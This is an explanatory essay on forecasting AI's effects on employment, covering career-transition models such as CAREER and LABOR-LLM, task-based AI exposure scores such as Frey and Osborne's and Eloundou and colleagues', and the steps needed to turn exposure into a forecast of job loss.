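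Giving people a random gender raised perplexity from 8.2 to 9.2, so the model's predictions for men and women with the same work history differ considerably. These differences make the predictions more accurate, because men and women did move into different occupations, but they also mean that the predictions reproduce past segregation.

### How well the models do

Athey and colleagues retrained CAREER on their own extracts of the surveys, which allows a direct comparison. (Their PSID sample has 31,056 people, against about 12,000 in the CAREER paper, so scores from one paper can't be set beside scores from the other.)

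| Score | Frequency table | CAREER | LABOR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on PSID, all observations | 14.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Perplexity on PSID, movers only | 60.0 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Telling movers from stayers (AUC), three surveys pooled | 0.639 | 0.776 | 0.781 |

The perplexities for LABOR-LLM are for the 13-billion-weight version and the AUC is for the smaller one. Neither used birth years, since CAREER doesn't.

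Most of the improvement comes between the table and CAREER. On average (geometric mean), the table gave a probability of about 7% to what people went on to do, and the two newer models gave about 12%. LABOR-LLM's main advantage over CAREER is probably practical, since a researcher can download Llama-2 but can't easily get 24 million resumes. The gap between the table and the newer models may be larger than reported. The formula that Athey and colleagues print for the table adds one to every cell in a row but only one to the row's total, so the probabilities in a row sum to more than one. If their code does the same, the table's score of 14.6 is better than it should be.

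The figures for movers measure only how well the model predicts which occupation a person enters, given that they move. The best model typically assigns a probability of about 4% to the correct occupation. That is about fourteen times the probability from a uniform guess, but still too low to be much help to an individual planning a career.

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen mover as more likely to move than a randomly chosen stayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best models score 0.78, which means they rank more than one in five such pairs incorrectly. Some of these errors are unavoidable because some recorded moves are miscoded stays, as the section on churn explained.

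For a forecast of how many people will leave an occupation, calibration matters more than ranking. In a calibrated model, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of moving do move. A model that gave every cashier a 17% chance of leaving couldn't tell cashiers apart, but it would get the total right if 17% left. Athey and colleagues sorted people into ten groups by predicted chance of moving and checked how many in each group moved. LABOR-LLM's predictions matched the results more closely than CAREER's, which were too low for some groups and too high for others. So these models can produce good totals, at least for people drawn from the same survey and years as the training data.

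### Further ahead, and on other people

In those tests, the training and test data both include earlier and later years. Vafa and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they trained CAREER only on data through 2014 and used it to forecast occupations in 2015, 2017 and 2019.

| Forecast distance | CAREER on NLSY97 | Best rival on NLSY97 | CAREER on PSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
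| 4 years | 21.6 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| 6 years | 30.2 | 36.3 | 23.2 |

Perplexity on NLSY97 nearly triples as the forecast horizon grows from two years to six. Some of this increase would occur even with a perfect model in an unchanging economy, because people have more time to change jobs and more jobs they might end up in. The test therefore can't separate ordinary uncertainty from the effect of a changing labour market.

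The test was also fairly easy. CAREER normally uses the calendar year as an input, which lets its predictions shift as the economy changes. It had no data from which to learn such shifts after 2014, so Vafa and colleagues reused the 2014 value for later years. In effect, the forecast for 2019 assumes that the labour market of 2014 continues. This assumption had a limited effect on accuracy because, on Deming and colleagues' figures, the 2010s up to 2019 were among the periods of least occupational change in the United States since 1880. The same method would have been less accurate for 2019 to 2022.

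Moving a model to a different group of people can reduce its accuracy as much as moving it forward in time. Athey and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on one survey and tested it on another, this time giving it birth years as well as calendar years. On PSID, the model scored 8.2 after fine-tuning on PSID, 9.9 after NLSY79 and 12.6 after NLSY97. When fine-tuned on the NLSY97 cohort, who were born in the early 1980s, it kept only about a third of its advantage over the frequency table, even though all three surveys are American and it could use both years to adjust.

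A model fine-tuned on all three surveys scored 8.1 on PSID, slightly better than one fine-tuned on PSID alone. More varied data therefore helps, but no survey yet covers careers in a labour market that AI has already transformed.

### Newer models

Research since then has mostly focused on recommending occupations to individuals. *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that ranks 3,007 occupations in a European classification, using a person's education and the order and timing of their past jobs. On 355,315 careers from resumes held by the Flemish public employment service, the correct occupation was among the model's top ten suggestions 41.1% of the time, compared with 34.2% for a frequency table. Its first suggestion was correct about 16% of the time. Johary and colleagues warn that these results aren't directly comparable with those for CAREER or LABOR-LLM, which use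 different data and tests.

When STEP predicted five moves in a row, with each prediction fed back in as if it had happened, its top-ten score fell from 41.3% to 28.7%. Its predictions were also closer to the worker's current occupation than real moves were, averaging 1.66 compared with 2.95 on a scale where 4 means a completely different major group. Johary and colleagues call this conservatism, though I expect even a perfect model would show some of it.

 

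The most likely individual destinations are nearby occupations. Long-distance moves are spread across thousands of occupations, few of them likely enough to make a top-ten list, so a reader of such lists would think careers are more orderly than they are.

A test on Walmart employees is closer to real forecasting, because the training data end before the test begins. *AdaptJobRec* (2025) reports results for a system trained on 932,854 job moves from 2022 and 2023 and tested on 471,495 moves from 2024. The system matched 12.8% of the real moves, compared with 8.4% for a version of Llama fine-tuned on the same records and 8.1% for simple frequencies.

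Dong, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Behind Next Occupation Recommendation*, trained a language model to write a reason for a worker's next move before predicting it. Real reasons are almost never recorded, so they had a stronger model, GPT-4.1, invent reasons and kept those that led to the right occupation. These reasons describe the worker's preferences. If someone took a warehouse job because their office closed, the invented reason would still be a preference for warehouse work. Dong and colleagues left out the candidate pool, hiring processes and labour market conditions because an individual can do little about them. That is sensible for career advice, but a forecast of job loss depends on these factors.

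### A probability under past hiring

All these models estimate a conditional probability, which is how often each outcome came next among people with a given history in data like these. Vafa and colleagues describe such a model as "predictive rather than structural". It includes no data on vacancies, wages or what technology can do. Employers' decisions affect the predictions only through the moves that past workers made. If 6% of cashiers became sales assistants, that figure reflects both how many cashiers wanted to and how many shops would take them, and the model cannot separate the two.

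It is still possible to turn the predictions into a headcount. Adding up the probability of occupation $j$ over everyone in the population, including people now in school or out of work, gives

$$\hat{E}_{j,t+1} = \sum_i P(y_{i,t+1}=j \mid \text{history}_i)$$

where $y_{i,t+1}$ is what person $i$ does next. Vafa and colleagues' introduction lists forecasts of rising and declining occupations among the uses of models like this. Such a forecast is reasonable if hiring continues as before. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, took on a different problem, testing how well language models anticipate changes in the demand for jobs. A transition model has no separate estimate of demand.

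The predictions also don't show who loses a job. "Unemployed" is one of the possible outcomes, but it includes both workers who were laid off and workers who quit without another job lined up. The models also miss many layoffs because most of the surveys' recent interviews are two years apart. A cashier who is laid off but has another cashier job by the next interview counts as having stayed. A laid-off cashier who becomes a sales assistant is recorded the same way as one who made that move for better pay. A transition model can therefore help estimate the total number of leavers in the first section's bookkeeping identity, but not how many quit or were laid off.

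### Two occupations that swap workers

A model can correctly predict the rate at which workers leave an occupation and still be wrong about the occupation's size. Suppose occupations A and B employ 1,000 people each. Every year 10% of A's workers move to B and 10% of B's workers move to A, and nobody else enters or leaves either occupation. A model trained on these records learns both rates correctly. Then A's employers cut back on hiring, and only 4% of B's workers move to A the next year. If 10% of A's workers still move to B, the model is right about how many leave A, but it predicts that A will stay at 1,000 workers when it actually falls to 940.

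| | Old hiring | New hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A's workers who stay in A | 900 | 900 |
| B's workers who move to A | 100 | 40 |
| **Employed in A a year later** | **1,000** | **940** |
| B's workers who stay in B | 900 | 960 |
| A's workers who move to B | 100 | 100 |
| **Employed in B a year later** | **1,000** | **1,060** |

The old model still predicts 1,000 for A. Its predictions for A's own workers remain right, since 90% of them stay and 10% leave, as before. A researcher who tried to find out whether A was in decline by checking the model against the careers of people in A would find nothing wrong, because the error is entirely in the predictions for people in B.

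The old model's prediction is worse in the second year. Given the new headcounts, it predicts that A will recover to 952, because it still assumes that 10% of B's workers will move to A, and B is now larger. A actually falls to 888. If the new rates last, A eventually settles at about 571, a loss of 43% of its jobs, even though its own workers leave at the same rate as before.

Perplexity would not reveal the problem either. The model's perplexity on B's workers improves from 1.38 before the change to 1.21 afterwards, because more of them now stay, which is the outcome the model rated most likely. A model retrained on the new rates would score 1.18, so even a direct comparison would show only a small difference. A good perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a headcount forecast is accurate.

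Retraining fixes the problem once enough new data arrive, but that can take a while. If a survey includes 50 workers from B, about five would move to A at the old rate and two at the new one. Even if the rate had not changed, two or fewer would move about one time in nine by chance.

### Prediction and counterfactual

In *Position*, which argues that machine-learning researchers should work on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, Lee (2026) connects this failure to two older ideas. One is distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The other is the Lucas critique, a version of the same problem in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one set of conditions may not hold when conditions change, because people and firms respond to the change. Lee recommends methods that update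 as new data arrive and that give ranges instead of single figures. These should help, though a range calculated from past hiring can be too narrow if hiring changes in a new way.

A related difficulty is that "what will happen to this worker?" and "what would happen if AI took over this work?" are different questions. The second asks for a counterfactual, the result of changing something while holding other things fixed. Suppose that 5% of bookkeepers move into payroll work each year. If software suddenly eliminates half of all bookkeeping jobs, it doesn't follow that 5% of the displaced bookkeepers will find payroll work. Past movers mostly went when a payroll office had a vacancy and they wanted it. Now thousands of people would be applying for the same few openings. Johary and colleagues raise a similar concern about career advice, which can stop helping, or even do harm, when many competing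 job seekers receive the same recommendation. (Some models do include vacancies and automation shocks, and the section on joining exposure to predicted moves describes them.)

Data on AI use don't solve this by themselves. Lee points out that firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages can lead them to invest in it. If hospitals short of clerks buy scheduling software, AI use may appear in the data alongside many job openings, even if the software reduces the number of clerks they need.

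Transition models can still help answer causal questions by estimating what would have happened without some event. Athey and colleagues note that researchers use predictive models this way. In the example, the old model's forecast of 1,000 is a good estimate of A's size had hiring not changed, and the shortfall of 60 measures the effect of the change. But the model can't identify what caused the change. A new licensing rule that kept B's workers out of A would produce the same shortfall as a machine that did part of A's work.

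## What an AI exposure score measures

Exposure scores consist almost entirely of information about what technology can do, which the transition models in the previous section do not include. Researchers build the scores by rating descriptions of each occupation's work, without using data on workers' past moves or vacancies. People often quote the scores as forecasts of job loss, though the researchers usually warn against this.

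### Ratings and weights

Most scores use O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks about 900 occupations down into nearly 19,000 tasks. The researcher rates each task, usually from 0 (the technology doesn't help) to 1 (it helps a lot), and takes a weighted average:

$$S_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, r_{k,i}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the rating of task $i$ in occupation $k$, and $w_{k,i}$ is its weight. The weights for each occupation add up to one.

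Suppose a receptionist at a veterinary clinic has five tasks. A chatbot could halve the time needed for emails and letters, so those tasks are rated 1. It could halve the time needed for patient records only if someone connected it to the clinic's database, so that task is rated 0.5.

| Task | Rating | Core task? | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer owners' emails | 1 | Yes | 10% |
| Write reminder letters | 1 | Yes | 10% |
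| Update patient records | 0.5 | Yes | 15% |
| Check in owners and their animals | 0 | Yes | 40% |
| Take payments | 0 | No | 25% |

O\*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental. If core tasks count double, the score is

$$\frac{2(1) + 2(1) + 2(0.5) + 2(0) + 1(0)}{9} = 0.56$$

If each task counts according to the time it takes, the score is

$$0.10(1) + 0.10(1) + 0.15(0.5) + 0.40(0) + 0.25(0) = 0.275$$

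Both weightings are defensible, and researchers use both. Many studies also count the workers in occupations that score above 0.5, so the choice of weighting determines whether this receptionist is counted.

Weights seem to matter less across the whole economy. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) recalculated a 2018 score by weighting tasks equally instead of by importance, and the two versions correlated at 0.986. So the choice of weights mainly affects conclusions about single occupations, and headcounts when large occupations are close to the threshold.

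### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most famous figure in this field comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which rated whole occupations instead of tasks. It estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment.

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

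To extend these labels to 702 occupations, they chose nine O\*NET measures of things that they expected machines to find hard:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

A statistical classifier then learned how the 70 labels varied with these measures. For an occupation with measures $x$, it gives the probability

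$$P(\text{computerisable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

where $f$ is a flexible function fitted to the labels. The 47% is the share of 2010 employment, or about 65 million jobs, in occupations where this probability was above 0.7. Another 33% of employment was in occupations below 0.3, and 19% was in between. Under this rule, an occupation at 0.71 counts as entirely at risk and one at 0.69 doesn't count at all.

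Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half. It scored an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the test compares their opinions on some occupations with their opinions on others, the score shows that the labels fitted the nine measures consistently, but not that the labels were right. The probabilities are best read as estimates of how likely the same group would have been to call an occupation automatable in 2013.

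*The Future of Employment* is explicit that it makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". It leaves out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and its time horizon is an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". The technology it had in mind was pattern recognition from large datasets, along with mobile robots and driverless vehicles. It assumed that creative work, social intelligence and complex handling of objects would stay out of reach over that period. (A later section covers how the predictions turned out.)

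Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 that people in the same occupation do different work. Using a survey in which workers described their own tasks, they put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%. Suppose that 100 bookkeepers have an average automation probability of 0.72. A study that scores the occupation counts all 100 as high risk. But if 40 mostly enter data and have a probability of 0.95, while 60 also advise clients and have a probability of 0.57, the average is the same but only 40 are above the 0.7 threshold. Scoring workers individually can also raise the count, since an occupation with an average of 0.68 may contain many workers above 0.7. It lowered the American total presumably because so many jobs had started above the threshold.

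### Abilities and time savings

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a score in 2021 based on ratings of human abilities. According to Steele and Cruz, the three researchers took ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, such as translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games. They asked 2,000 online survey respondents whether each application could be used for each of 52 abilities in O\*NET. An occupation's score depends on the ratings of the abilities it needs, weighted by how important and common they are in the work.

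This approach works even for tasks that nobody has rated. However, it gives an ability such as reading comprehension the same rating whether a worker uses it on a contract or on a child's homework, and it can't show which part of a job AI would affect. The scores are also relative, with a mean of 0 and a range from −2.67 to 1.53, so a score of 0 means average exposure rather than no exposure.

Most current work uses time savings instead. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Each task gets one of three labels:

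- E0: no, or only with a loss of quality.
- E1: yes, with a chatbot alone.
- E2: yes, but only with further software built on the model, including tools that handle images.

An occupation then has three scores, which differ in how much credit they give to software that may not exist yet:

$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5\,E2, \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

In these formulas, E1 and E2 are the weighted shares of tasks with each label. The receptionist, with core tasks counted double, would score 0.44 on alpha, 0.56 on beta and 0.67 on zeta. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, scores based on human ratings averaged 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46 across occupations on the same three measures. The share of American workers in occupations with more than half of tasks exposed was about 3% on alpha, 19% on beta and 49% on zeta.

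The chatbot in the instructions was from the GPT-3.5 family and could read and write text and code. The raters were Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for the company. They knew what language models could do but not necessarily what an acute care nurse, for example, does all day. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, which they attribute to ignoring how much each task matters to the job.

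GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and later studies often use its labels. On alpha, its ratings agreed with the human ones 81% of the time, but about 75% agreement would be expected by chance because each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed. The correlation was only 0.22. These figures imply that both marked the same task as directly exposed in about 5% of cases, so roughly two-thirds of the tasks that one marked were not marked by the other. Agreement was considerably better on beta and zeta, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.65.

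### Scores from observed use

AI companies can see what people use their products for. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a score that sorts conversations with Claude by O\*NET task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the score for a task as a product of three terms:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{\text{uses}_i \geq 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \geq 0.5\} \times a_i$$

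The first two terms are 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The third, $a_i$, is 0.5 if people only use Claude to help with the task and rises to 1 if they always hand the task over to it.

A task therefore scores 0 until it has 100 recorded uses, at which point it can score 0.5 or more, and further use doesn't raise the score. The second condition filters tasks by Eloundou and colleagues' beta ratings from 2023. If GPT-4 rated a task then as one a language model couldn't help with, the task scores 0 however many people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of tasks score above zero. The average across occupations is 0.08 and the highest is 0.73.

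Microsoft researchers have mapped conversations with Bing Copilot to work activities in a similar way. OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT are less detailed, with only 41 broad activities such as "getting information". Nearly every occupation involves most of these, so they barely distinguish one occupation from another. When Steele and Cruz calculated a score from the ChatGPT data, all occupations fell between 27% and 40%. Their score from Claude data ranged from 5% to 62%.

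Even these scores depend heavily on judgment. Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could do 80% of each task in the group with the most Claude use, and 5% of each task for which they saw no use, which was about 85% of tasks. These assumed percentages determine how exposed the economy looks overall, although the usage data determine much of the ranking of occupations.

Low use of one product is weak evidence that AI can't do something. Lawyers may use a specialised legal service, and hospitals may not allow staff to paste patient records into a chatbot. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated the time saved at each step. Claude use was low for 79% of the tasks where the simulation predicted substantial savings. Wan and colleagues conclude that use lags behind what the models could do. Apart from chatbots'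 own limits, such as being unable to do physical work, they name privacy rules and companies' closed systems as the main obstacles. Their result would look much the same if the simulation overestimated the time real workers save.

### How far the scores disagree

Steele and Cruz compared seven scores, including their own. Besides the scores described above, they included one by Michael Webb, who matched the wording of AI patents to task descriptions, and one by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, who had online workers judge activities against a 23-point rubric on machine learning. Steele and Cruz left the Anthropic score out of most comparisons because it had a correlation of 0.89 with their own.

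| Score | Two most exposed occupations | As pay rises, exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter | Falls |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) | Mechanical drafter, mortician | Stays about the same |
| Webb (2020) | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician | Rises |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner | Rises |
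| Eloundou and colleagues | Telephone operator, telemarketer | Rises |
| Steele and Cruz | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst | Rises |

The three oldest scores correlate very little with one another or with the later ones. Lawyers are in Frey and Osborne's low-risk group because Frey and Osborne treated negotiation and persuasion as obstacles to automation. But lawyers are among the most exposed in Felten's score, because his survey respondents thought that AI could help with language.

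Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things, which an identical number can conceal. Three of the studies report a figure of 47%, but only those of Eloundou and colleagues and Wan and colleagues are at all comparable. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs are in occupations that machines could probably take over completely. Eloundou and colleagues found that at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations are exposed on zeta, the most generous version of their exposure measure. Wan and colleagues found that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations.

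Steele and Cruz respond to the disagreement by averaging five of the scores, to give people choosing a career a clearer signal. Averaging helps when scores measure the same thing with independent errors. It is harder to justify here, because an average of patent wording, survey answers about abilities and recorded chatbot use has no obvious meaning. The average may still be a reasonable precaution for a student who doesn't know which score to trust.

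Scores can also disagree when the question stays the same. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues against relying on a language model's opinion alone, as the GPT-4 ratings did. In its tests, raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 changed the labels of more than 20% of tasks. Fewer than 1.6% of labels changed when the model also received relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about working conditions.

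A model that sees the same articles each time is likely to vary less in its labels, so a repeatable label can still be wrong. Mouchel and colleagues also had five people judge 200 tasks where the evidence had changed the label, and the majority preferred the new label in 70% of cases. But the judges were authors and members of their research group, and their agreement with one another was only moderate.

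*Who Counts as Exposed?*, a later paper by the same team, tested these choices more thoroughly. Seven language models rated every task in O\*NET, with and without the added evidence and accompanying reasoning instructions. Adding both lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31 but didn't make the models better at distinguishing tasks with Claude use from tasks without it. Even with the same instructions and evidence, the models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.37.

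The credit given to tasks that need further software, labeled E2, had the largest effect. These tasks count for nothing in alpha, half in beta and fully in zeta. Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 under each choice. Their "fitted" version gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match Claude use.

| Credit for tasks that need further software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
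|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the 2023 ratings, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending on how much credit software-dependent tasks get. That weight also determines whether the 2026 ratings give a higher or lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 ratings. The ranking of occupations is steadier. The fitted 2026 ratings and the 2023 ratings have a rank correlation of 0.92 when software-dependent tasks get half credit, though it falls to 0.54 when they get none.

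Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on what the score is for. That is true of a score without a date, but it seems slightly too strong for one with a date, such as "exposed by 2028", because researchers could check later how much of the software had been built.

Fitting the ratings to Claude use also changes who counts as exposed. Under the 2023 ratings, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5. Under the fitted ratings, only 0.5% were. The share among the highest-paid fifth rose from 34% to 38%. A retraining programme that relied on the fitted score would pass over nearly all low-paid workers, partly because people in their occupations don't use Claude much. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do.

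### Equal scores, different work

Two occupations can have the same score even if their exposed tasks are very different. Suppose a dental practice manager has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the week, and AI can halve the time needed for four of them: preparing the rota, the minutes, the supply orders and the newsletter. A tax preparer spends 40% of the week filling in returns and the rest meeting clients and collecting their papers, and AI can halve the time spent on returns. If the score weights each task by the time it takes, both occupations score 0.4, and AI could save both workers about a fifth of their week.

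The manager would do four side tasks faster. The tax preparer's exposed task is the one clients pay for, and the other 60% of the work exists only because of it. The score adds up the exposed time but doesn't record which tasks it came from. The next section covers how this difference affects the demand for workers.

Two occupations with the same exposure score, such as 0.4, could also see opposite outcomes, depending on how skilled the exposed tasks are. Steele and Cruz cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more people but lowers its pay, while automating its simpler tasks does the reverse.

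Real occupations with similar scores can be just as different. In GPT-4's 2023 ratings, paralegals scored 0.53, market research analysts 0.50 and general paediatricians 0.48. In the fitted 2026 ratings, they scored 0.86, 0.89 and 0.05 respectively. One reason is that the newer instructions have the models rate each task by the activity that takes up most of its time. If a task consists mostly of examining a child, faster note-taking no longer makes it exposed.

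### When AI outgrows the score

The score for paralegals also rose because AI improved. The 2023 instructions described a chatbot that produced text. The 2026 instructions describe an agent that browses the web, fills in forms, edits documents and manages email through the worker's own accounts. Some tasks that once needed extra software no longer do, so the 2023 score places paralegals in the middle of the range when they now belong near the top.

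But a change in a score doesn't measure AI's progress, because the raters, instructions and weights changed at the same time. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 between the same two sets of ratings, even though AI didn't get worse at transcribing speech in those three years. The newer method is much stricter about work that happens in person and in real time.

Frey and Osborne's scores have become outdated in a different way. They rated mathematicians as hard to automate because the work requires originality, quoting O\*NET's description of the job as developing "new principles and new relationships between existing mathematical principles". AI systems now prove new theorems. But running their classifier again on current O\*NET data would change little, since a mathematician's work still requires as much originality. The 70 labels from 2013 record their view of what machines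 could do, so updating that view would require new labels.

Scores for language models go out of date faster because they depend on the models available when the instructions were written. Mouchel and colleagues release their scores in dated versions and have built software to re-rate tasks as new evidence appears. They note that studies of employment in 2026 still use the 2023 ratings. Those studies compare occupations by how exposed they looked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot and to the software people then imagined building on it.

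## The argument from exposure to job loss, step by step

To turn an exposure score into a forecast of job loss, a forecaster has to add what employers, customers and workers will do next. People who say that exposed workers will lose their jobs are usually relying on an argument with six premises:

1. AI can do the occupation's tasks.
2. Employers adopt it.
3. It replaces labour rather than helping workers do more.
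4. Demand for the output does not grow enough to compensate.
5. Employers cut people, rather than hours, pay or hiring.
6. The people they cut do not find comparable work.

Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should be about 26% confident in the whole argument. But most of the premises are matters of degree. If AI takes over half of an occupation's work instead of all of it, the argument still supports a forecast of job loss, but a smaller one.

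### Doing the tasks

The claim that AI can do the work looks strongest for office jobs. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, marketing, translation and coding, even though most of their paper is about how AI could help workers.

One objection is that many exposure scores count a task as exposed if AI can halve the time it takes, even though a person still has to do the rest. Replacing that person takes more reliable software than helping them does. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automated tool has to be nearly flawless, and they point out that nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up values. A tool that advises an expert can make more mistakes and still be useful.

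Employers may accept a lower standard than that. Customer service agents also give wrong answers, and a company will compare the AI's errors and cost with theirs. AI can also replace some workers without doing every task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI is most useful when it can run several in a row. Suppose an insurance clerk handles each claim in six steps and AI can do three of them. The job's exposure score is the same whichever three they are. If they are the first three, the clerk checks the result once and carries on. If they are the first, third and fifth, the clerk has to check and take over three times, which removes much of the saving.

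### Adoption

Generative AI is easier to install than most earlier workplace technology, since an office worker can use a chatbot through a browser. Employers may also gain more from each additional task they automate. In a comment on Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues' *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), a study of patents and employment, the economist William Kerr describes a warehouse where all but one task is automated. Automating the last task can be worth more than the wages it saves, because the owner no longer has to leave room for people and can move or rearrange the whole building.

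Still, earlier technologies often took a long time to spread. In the discussion of the same study, John Haltiwanger noted that barcodes were patented in 1952 but took decades to transform retail work. Some attempts at automation fail altogether. Kerr gives the example of Kernel, a New York restaurant that opened in 2024 with a robot arm and a plan to run on three staff instead of ten or more.

A delay doesn't refute the forecast, though. Schmidt and colleagues find that the effect of a decade's inventions on employment keeps growing for about fifty years. Slow adoption so far is also weak evidence about the next few years. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), employers may do best to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can jump even if AI improves smoothly. Delay matters mainly because it allows more of the job loss to happen through attrition.

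### Replacing workers or helping them

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses cameras and sensors to guide untrained people through repairs, and its developers hope robots will eventually replace these workers. The other analyzes a qualified mechanic's photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork. An exposure score could be the same for both tools because they speed up the same repairs, even though the first makes a mechanic's training nearly worthless and the second makes it more valuable.

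Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at helping experts than at replacing them in most cases. *O-Ring Automation* gives a reason that workers helped by AI may become more valuable. Suppose a restaurant manager spends 20 hours a week on scheduling and 20 on training staff, and the value of the result is the product of the two, or 400. If AI takes over the scheduling and does it as well as the manager did, the manager can spend all 40 hours on training, and the value rises to 800. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, because the scores add the tasks up.

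Some evidence suggests that full replacement would suit only part of the work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a dataset in which about 46% of tasks were good candidates for automation, while some human involvement was preferable for a similar share.

Firms may not choose AI that helps workers, however. Acemoglu and colleagues say that leading firms expect a better return from automating expertise than from making it more valuable. And even if AI only helps workers, employment in their occupation could fall. If each restaurant manager gets twice as much done, for example, a chain may need fewer managers unless it opens more restaurants.

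### Evidence from patents

The effect on employment also depends on which tasks a technology affects. Schmidt, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested this with patents and census data from 1850 to 2020.

A language model searched the web and listed the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, about fourteen per occupation. Another model summarised each patent. The summaries and tasks were then converted into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which were used to measure how similar each patent was to each task. A task counts as exposed to a patent if their similarity is in the top 5% for that period. A task's exposure, $e_j$, is the share of the period's patents to which it is exposed.

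For an occupation with $J$ tasks, they calculated the average exposure and its concentration:

$$m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j, \qquad C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - m)^2$$

Suppose exposure is measured from 0 to 1 and two occupations have four tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.5. In the second, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and two have 0. Average exposure is 0.5 in both, but concentration is 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Workers in the second occupation can move their time to the two tasks that machines don't do and become more productive there, while workers in the first have no such tasks.

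Average exposure should therefore reduce employment, and concentration should partly offset the fall. The model comes from Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, who studied AI exposure across firms and found the same two effects. Schmidt and colleagues' historical estimates also fit it:

| Difference between occupations | Employment growth over ten years |
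|---|---|
| Average exposure higher by one standard deviation, same concentration | 11 to 13 points lower |
| Concentration higher by one standard deviation, same average | 6 to 7 points higher |
| Average exposure higher by one standard deviation, ignoring concentration | 6 to 7 points lower |

The last row is smaller because occupations with high average exposure usually have high concentration too.

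These effects are large, but they are averages across hundreds of occupations. Employment growth varies so much between occupations (its standard deviation is about 75% per decade) that the ten-year regressions explain less than 5% of the variation within each decade. Knowing an occupation's exposure would therefore have improved a forecast of its employment only a little. The estimates for 1880 to 1920 are close to zero.

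The estimates are also relative, because Schmidt and colleagues compare occupations within the same decade. They therefore leave out changes in employment common to all occupations. They can show that exposed occupations grew more slowly than others, but not that technology reduced the total number of jobs.

Christina Patterson, who also commented on the study, questions what the concentration result means. She asked a language model for the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator and got twelve, including plugging in cords and watching lights. Most were parts of one task, connecting calls, which the model estimated at roughly 80% of the job. The automatic exchange took over that task, but it would appear to affect many of the twelve listed tasks, so its measured concentration would be low. Measured concentration would be high for a technology that affected only a few minor tasks. The result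 may therefore mean only that occupations do better when technology doesn't affect their core task, whether or not workers shift their time to other tasks.

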